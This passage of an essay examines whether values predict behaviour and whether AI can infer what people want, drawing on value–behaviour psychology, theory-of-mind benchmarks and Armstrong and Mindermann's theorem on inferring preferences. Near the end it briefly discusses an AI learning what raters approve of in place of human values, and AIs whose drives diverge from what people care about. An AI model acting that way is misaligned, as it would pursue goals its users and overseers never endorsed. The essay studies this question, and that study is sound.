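Park and colleagues later repeated some of the same checks with Claude Opus 5.5 and got a more encouraging result. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person on 73 percent of survey questions, and with a generic simulation that knew nothing about the person on 64 percent. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the real person on 61 percent and with the generic simulation on 75 percent. So rich information can make a simulation resemble a particular person. But Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey and an interview on related topics, whereas the twins had to respond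 to situations unlike any in their data. Knowing someone's stated values seems to help most in predicting what else they will say about themselves.

### How well values predict everyday acts

Psychologists had studied the link between values and behaviour long before anyone could simulate a person. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose everyday acts that ought to express each of ten values, and compared how often people did them with how much they cared about the value. The strength of the link varied a great deal:

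| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Benevolence, which means caring about the people close to you, hardly predicts kind acts. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that this is because of social pressure. Nearly everyone helps a friend move house because friends expect it, so a forecaster learns little by asking who values helping. Nobody expects you to go skydiving, so the people who do it are mostly those who value stimulation, meaning excitement. On this account, benevolence may matter to people as much as stimulation does, even though it predicts less well who will act.

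A later study in Russia, also called *Values and behavior*, measured 19 values. Eighteen of them each correlated most strongly with the behaviour the researchers had chosen to express it. This is good evidence that values are connected to particular acts, even where the connection is weak.

Studies of this kind have usually found weak to moderate relations, which in psychology often means correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, Evers, Schwartz and colleagues found that the relation is stronger among people who consider the value important. They found the same pattern for behaviour that circumstances limit, such as spending on clothes and shoes. Knowing that Rosa cares intensely about her independence would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing that her neighbour is lukewarm about his. But the study relied on people's own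 reports of their behaviour. Someone who wants to seem adventurous could exaggerate both how much they value adventure and how often they seek it, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A simulation may contain a person's values and still not use them when it predicts what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a simple version of this problem, involving beliefs rather than values. The researchers used language models to generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human judges approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after she has paid, whether that was reasonable.

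Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised that a character did not know something, but often predicted that the character would act as if they knew it. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, it predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, and did not account for the neighbour being unable to see inside the box.

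These errors concern belief rather than desire. The models' predictions correctly relied on everyone's desire to avoid snakes and mouldy food, but failed because they combined it with the wrong belief.

Gu and colleagues then reminded each model of its own answer about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent. This is unusually direct evidence for Dennett's claim that attributing mental states improves prediction, because the story and the model stayed the same and only the explicit attribution was new. But the reminder also hinted that the character's knowledge was relevant, which may account for some of the improvement.

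The gap persists in small models that anyone can download. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4 percent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 percent. Gu and colleagues had measured 38.5 percent for the same model without a reminder, so the score depends partly on how the test is run. GPT-5 is the most recent leading model in either study, and later models may well do better.

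### Looking for beliefs and desires inside a model

Researchers can also look for attributed beliefs in a model's internal activity. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied two-player games. They gave two small models stories about people with false beliefs and trained *probes*, simple programs designed to detect a particular fact from a model's activity. The probes could distinguish what the character believed from what was true in the story. The survey also reports that Bortoletto and colleagues found such representations to be more reliable in larger models. But irrelevant changes in wording still disturbed the representations of other people's beliefs, while those of the true situation stayed fairly stable.

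A probe might detect information that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) did this with models that process both images and text. It identified the components most sensitive to the difference between true and false beliefs, then pushed their activity in the direction the probes had found. The models then handled beliefs better.

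Removing the components is a stricter test. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), researchers located the parts of 20 language models most involved in reasoning about minds, switched them off, and compared the damage with the effect of switching off the least active parts. If the models rely on these parts, their scores should fall on questions about mental states and about what speakers imply, but not on basic tests of language. The paper reports evidence that models use their reasoning about minds to work out what speakers mean.

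These parts may not be specifically about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found one group of components in Qwen2.5-14B that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another that retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when the model answered questions about out-of-date photographs and in a task about aliasing, where two names in a computer program refer to the same data. The model seems to process a false belief like any other record that no longer matches the facts.

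Dennett would probably accept calling this attributing a belief, since he did not mind people calling a chess computer's information its beliefs. But a photograph does not do anything. To predict that a character will look for her keys in the drawer where she left them, a model must represent both that she wants the keys and where she thinks they are.

There is less evidence about desires. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a way to look for them using two copies of one model. The first copy processes a dialogue. The researchers then transfer some of its internal activity to the second copy and ask that copy what a speaker believes, wants or intends. If the second copy answers correctly, the transferred activity must have contained information about the speaker's mental state. A correct answer wouldn't show that the first copy uses this information to predict what the speaker will do. GPT-4o's answers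 about Mary show that a model can identify a mental state without using it to predict behaviour.

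## A perfect predictor that still does not know what people want

Researchers can search a model for signs that it represents someone's desires, but the model may represent them even if the search finds nothing. John Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that any model that predicts the world well enough must contain human values, because people are part of the world and their values affect what they do. But an earlier mathematical proof suggests that such a model could predict people perfectly without determining what they want.

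### Finding the values in a model

Wentworth, an AI researcher, imagines a simulation of every molecule in some people's bodies, much like the calculation Dennett's Martian performs. The simulation would predict everything these people's values led them to do, so it would contain those values in the same sense that their bodies do. But someone who wanted to build a machine that served these values would still have to say which patterns of molecules the values were. Wentworth thinks this is the hard part, and that predictive power alone is therefore not enough to define human values.

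No practical system can track every molecule, so a good predictor has to summarise. In Wentworth's example, the exact position of a molecule in a tree's bark makes no difference to anything far away, because moving air drowns out the effect. The concept of a tree leaves out such details and keeps what does make a difference. Neural networks that learn only to predict often develop a simple internal marker for trees, such as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth calls such a summary a *natural abstraction* and expects many different predictors to arrive at the same ones. He thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a predictor with a good summary of people would probably have a part that represents their values.

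He gave this a probability of about 70 percent for a broad class of systems that learn by predicting. If it happened, he put the chance that later training would lead an AI to pursue those values at 10 to 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 percent, and his overall estimate for the short term was about 10 percent.

In a later comment, Wentworth said that the 70 percent referred to the *things people care about*, and raised it to at least 85 percent. He was less sure that the values themselves were a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. This claim is weaker than the one in the original essay, which applied the figure to human values. A predictor might have clear concepts of cake, health and Anna's mother, all of which Anna cares about, without representing how much she wants each or which she would put first after thinking it over.

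### Four readings of a walk home

Suppose Anna passes a cake shop on her way home from work. She walks past when she isn't hungry and buys a slice when she is. Her flatmate would probably say that she is trying to eat less sugar but gives in when she is hungry.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that very different accounts fit equally well. Their reward function scores each act in each situation, and the planner, biases included, turns those scores into a *policy*, the full rule of what the person does in every situation:

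planner applied to reward function = policy

The observer in the proof knows Anna's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It now has to work backwards to her wants. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the same thing, but usually assumes a planner, and this observer has to infer the planner as well. At least four combinations give Anna's policy:

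| Reading | Wants when not hungry | Wants when hungry | How Anna chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is trying to eat less sugar | Walk past 1, buy 0 | Walk past 1, buy 0 | Takes the higher number, but the lower one when hungry |
| She wants nothing | Both 0 | Both 0 | Follows a fixed rule: buy only when hungry |
| She wants exactly what she does | Walk past 1, buy 0 | Walk past 0, buy 1 | Always takes the higher number |
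| She wants the opposite of what she does | Walk past −1, buy 0 | Walk past 0, buy −1 | Always takes the lower number |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three *degenerate*. They also prove that any reward function can fit Anna's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does whatever Anna does.

The four readings of Anna's behaviour lead to the same forecasts but imply different ways to help her. If she is trying to eat less sugar, a friend could offer her a sandwich before she leaves work. If she wants nothing, nobody can help or harm her. If she wants to do exactly what she does, she needs no help. If she wants the opposite, the friend should push her into the shop when she is full and drag her away when she is hungry. Whatever the friend does, there is some set of wants, consistent with Anna's behaviour, for which the friend's loss is at least half the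 worst possible loss.

Dennett could object that the degenerate readings don't help us predict Anna, because nobody can fill in their numbers without first knowing what she does. In that respect they resemble the lectern's desire to stay where it is. This is a good objection to those three readings, but it doesn't rule out one that reverses the flatmate's, in which Anna wants as much sugar as she can get, so walking past scores −1 and buying scores 0. She normally chooses the option with the lower number, but chooses the higher one when she is hungry.

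The reversed reading works just as well in new situations, because the two reversals cancel out. If the shop started selling sugar-free cake, the flatmate might give it a 2 and expect Anna to buy some even when she wasn't hungry. The reversed reading gives it −2 but assumes Anna takes the lowest number, so the prediction is the same.

### Why simplicity does not decide

When two theories fit equally well, people usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern.

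Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy is a million bits long, and that a small operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, takes 50 bits. No reading can be shorter than 999,950 bits, because adding the 50-bit operation to it would give a program for her policy shorter than a million bits. The reading on which she wants nothing needs at most about 1,000,050 bits, since it consists of her policy and a statement that every want is zero. The flatmate's reading can therefore be at most about 100 bits shorter than that one. The reversed reading is almost the same length as the flatmate's, since they differ only by two minus signs.

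Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the flatmate's reading is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Unlike an account without wants, one that separates wants from mistakes needs figures like these for every situation.

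The conjecture is less secure than the proof. A critic has pointed out that a very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce what it explains. If wants and biases generate Anna's behaviour, the shortest program for her policy may already contain them. The critic adds that one could invent a degenerate physics in the same way, with an empty universe at the start and laws that list every later event, yet few philosophers would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. But even if the critic is right and the flatmate's reading is the shortest of all, it would be only slightly shorter than the reversed reading.

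### Counting computing time

Length alone is a poor measure for Dennett's argument, which is about saving work. The rule for his grid of cells is very short but enormously slow to use. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add running time to the cost of a reading, in two ways:

cost = length of program + logarithm of running time

cost = length of program + running time

Computation time seems to count against the reading on which Anna wants exactly what she does. The planner has to compute a number for every act available to Anna to find the highest, and each computation involves working out what she would do. With twenty acts, that is twenty times the work. This hardly matters on the first measure, because the base-2 logarithm of 20 is only about 4.3, but it could matter a great deal on the second.

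Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner can avoid the extra work if it receives the program that computes Anna's wants instead of just the numbers. It can then detect that this program only checks whether an act is the one Anna would choose, and run her policy once. The reading on which she wants nothing doesn't need this trick, because its planner doesn't use her wants.

They also consider limiting the complexity of the wants or of the planner separately. This fails because the reading on which Anna wants nothing has the simplest possible wants, and the one on which she never errs has a very simple planner. Requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude both readings, but it would still allow a mixture on which, say, Anna wants nothing on weekdays and at weekends wants to do exactly what she does.

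Counting a program's running time as well as its length excludes some of Dennett's rivals. The Martian's calculation is too slow, and a printed list of everything Anna would ever do is too long. The most efficient program that remains may well work as Dennett described, by keeping track of what Anna is after and how she could get it. But someone who interprets Anna without attributing wants to her can accept that whole program and call it the planner. So efficiency may favour a program with a part that functions as a desire, but it does not determine whether to call that part a desire, a habit or a mistake.

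### A stance for helping people

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, concludes that people use two stances where Dennett described one. They use the intentional stance to predict someone and the *preference stance* to work out what that person prefers, in order to provide it. People rarely notice the difference because they do both with what Armstrong calls an empathy machine, an evolved tendency to model others as being like themselves. He thinks this tendency works well for prediction because human goals and people's expectations of one another evolved together.

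The same tendency would add a lot of complexity to anything that did not already have it. People once found it natural to think that thunder meant Thor was angry, although an angry god is much more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict and manipulate people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational. He adds, "It would not be wrong." In his view, a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to adopt, not a fact about the world.

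This goes further than the theorem, which concerns only what an observer can infer from behaviour. Another appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper suggests that looking inside someone could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a program, someone could read its code to check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That would depend on the labels in the code meaning what they seem to mean, and a brain has no such labels.

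Sometimes even a machine's full code doesn't show what the machine wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until someone flips a switch, then press a second button until someone flips it back. The switch might override what the machine really wants, release it from a constraint, or change what it enjoys. Similarly, if an advertisement led Anna to buy cake every day, her friends could disagree about whether it had tempted her, freed her from an unnecessary worry, or changed her tastes.

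### Small mistakes about the planner

Researchers who infer wants from behaviour start by assuming a model of how people plan, such as hyperbolic discounting, which can lead someone to put off a paper. The model is never exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred wants.

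Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two sets of wants on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both rank every course of action in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount the future at a constant rate, an observer who gets this rate even slightly wrong cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Anna's choice can show how this happens. Suppose that eating cake is worth 10 to her, that her regret an hour later is worth −10, and that she gives anything an hour away 0.90 of its full weight. Going into the shop is then worth:

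10 − 0.90 × 10 = 1

Walking past is worth 0, so she goes in. An observer can tell how strongly the shop attracts her, but thinks that she gives the later hour 0.95 of its full weight. One explanation that fits is that she loathes cake but loves how she feels afterwards:

−94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1

This predicts her visit perfectly. But someone who had these wants and Anna's real discounting would walk past:

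−94 + 0.90 × 100 = −4

If the observer had used 0.90, every set of wants that fitted Anna's behaviour would have ranked going in above walking past. A smaller error has the same effect when the inferred values are larger. With 0.901, for example, the observer could infer a value of −4,504 for the cake and 5,000 for the hour afterwards.

Skalse and Abate find a similar sensitivity to small errors about where a person's actions lead. Errors about how randomly the person chooses are harmless by comparison. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they showed that an observer can completely misjudge this randomness and still rank the options correctly.

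These are worst cases. Nobody would believe that Anna eats cake for the sake of the hour afterwards, so an observer who considered only plausible wants might avoid the mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates could help, but the restriction must not exclude what the person really wants.

A change in the situation could also expose the error. If Anna's regret came after two hours instead of one, going in would be worth 10 − 0.90² × 10 = 1.9 to her, so she would still go in. The observer would calculate its value as −94 + 0.95² × 100 = −3.75 and wrongly expect her to walk past. Further predictions can therefore correct some mistakes about wants, though no prediction can expose the reversed reading.

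### Efficient prediction without human psychology

The AI researcher Charlie Steiner argued in 2019 that a system might predict people efficiently without describing them as people do. Suppose you want an AI to learn that you want to eat a strawberry, so you let it model the world as accurately as it can and then add a rule that you are an agent with desires. Steiner objects that *eating* and *strawberry* are also human ways of dividing up the world. People usually think of opening or locking a door, while an experienced thief may think of how to get round it. An AI that modelled strawberries as arrangements of molecules would lack the concepts needed to describe your desire.

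Wentworth can answer this, since a strawberry is probably as natural an abstraction as a tree. Steiner's other argument is harder to answer. People may attribute desires because it is efficient, but their psychological theories have changed over history, so more than one theory must be workable. An AI trained to predict efficiently could therefore develop yet another one. Steiner concludes that for an AI to understand people as they understand each other, it needs information from people about how they do it.

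The research on gambling partly supports him. BEAST and prospect theory explain the same choices very differently, but both attribute to people a desire for money. People in different periods may also have differed more in how they explained character than in whether they attributed wants. For example, a medieval physician who blamed a patient's temper on yellow bile would still have expected him to want food.

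### Whether the rival readings matter

Dennett called rival interpretations of people practically negligible, and some readers of Armstrong's essay replied similarly. One reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich, but could have stabbed themselves instead. The reader must have wanted to be stabbed if people want the opposite of what they do, and must not have cared either way if people want nothing. The reader thought this was enough reason to reject both interpretations. Another reader suggested assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want.

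Armstrong agreed that any particular rival reading is easy to exclude, but replied that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing in the right answer by hand. The reader who brought up the knife still expected a few such tests to remove most of the harmful readings, and the two did not settle the matter. Another concern in the discussion was that an AI that assumes people get what they want might infer that they want a disaster if their actions are making one more likely.

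The knife example is persuasive because hardly anyone fails completely at getting what they want. This is a weak form of Dennett's assumption that people are mostly rational, and is enough to exclude the reversed reading. But an observer has to start with this assumption, because the reversed reading predicts behavior equally well. Dennett can accept this more easily than Wentworth, since rationality was part of the intentional stance from the start.

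Some of the remaining rival explanations are sensible. Perhaps Anna, when she is hungry, wants cake more than she wants to avoid sugar, and makes no mistake in buying it. Or perhaps she has a lasting preference for less sugar, and hunger makes her act against it. She is reasonably rational under both explanations, but they differ on whether buying the slice is a mistake, and so on whether her momentary want or a deeper one counts as what she wants.

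People often agree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as rational. People did not learn these assumptions from observation. But in one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the case for the other side. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay thought that people understand each other's intentions well only within groups of similar people.

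However, an AI could learn these assumptions instead of having them built in. If Anna's friends would all call the cake a lapse, a system that can predict what they will say has learned to apply their assumptions, wherever the friends got them.

### Learning what people say about their values

Language models learn from this kind of evidence. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that because people write to achieve goals, a model that predicts the next word can infer and represent properties of the person who probably wrote the text. Suppose Anna writes to her sister, "I had the cake again, and I wish I". A good predictor will expect "hadn't". It should expect a different ending from a colleague who boasts about her baking.

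A perfect predictor of Anna must also predict her conversations, including when she would use words such as "want", "regret" and "ought". Whatever else it uses, it needs some representation of how people attribute desires, because they do it aloud all the time. This is a good answer to Steiner, because what people say already contains the information from people about people that he asks for.

The theorem still holds, because speaking is another kind of act. If Anna wants nothing, her fixed rule includes saying "I wish I hadn't". But the predictor can now forecast which reading people would accept. For example, it would predict that Anna's sister would explain the cake by saying that Anna gave in.

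We can test whether such a predictor has learned people's values or only how they talk about them by looking at cases where the two differ. Suppose Anna doesn't mind sugar but, to please her flatmate, who disapproves of it, tells him she is giving it up. A model can predict what she tells him without representing what she thinks, but it will better predict her diary, her conversations with other friends and what she buys on holiday if it distinguishes the two.

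Existing models do this poorly, as Park and colleagues' simulations did when real money was at stake.

A perfect predictor would not have this weakness, but it could still fail to know what a person wants. Suppose Anna sincerely says every morning that she wants to give up sugar, and just as sincerely says every evening that life is too short to give it up. The predictor foresees both statements and every slice of cake she eats, but its forecasts are the same whichever statement expresses her values. It could also forecast what most people would say she wants, or what she would say herself after a week's thought. But treating either forecast as the answer requires a rule about whose judgment counts and when, and Armstrong and Mindermann think observation cannot supply that kind of assumption.

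Wentworth described a similar difficulty in training an AI on data about what people want. The AI might learn the process that produced the data, such as what human raters tend to approve of, instead of people's values. He hoped the data could be noisy enough to make the values easier to learn than the process, but still accurate enough to indicate what the values are. He conceded that this balance might not exist.

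Still, people's reflective values are closer to what they say than one might expect. People express what they endorse on reflection mostly in words, whereas hunger doesn't depend on what anyone says about it. A predictor that knew what Anna would sincerely say after careful thought would know a good deal about her reflective values, though someone would still have to decide what counts as careful thought. It would also know most of her momentary wants and stable preferences as well as a close friend does, because her words and behaviour usually agree about those.

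Knowing what people value is different from caring about it. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking. An AI learns facts about words like "love" and "kindness" because they help it predict the next word. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes it only slightly more likely to pursue what people mean by those words. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typing errors. These changes improve the monkeys' chances enormously, but the task is still hopeless. On their account, an AI's drives come from a tangle of forces inside it, and human concepts may get mixed up in those drives without the AI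 caring about them in the way people do. Their argument applies even to an AI that, like Dennett's chess player, knows exactly what someone else wants without wanting it too.
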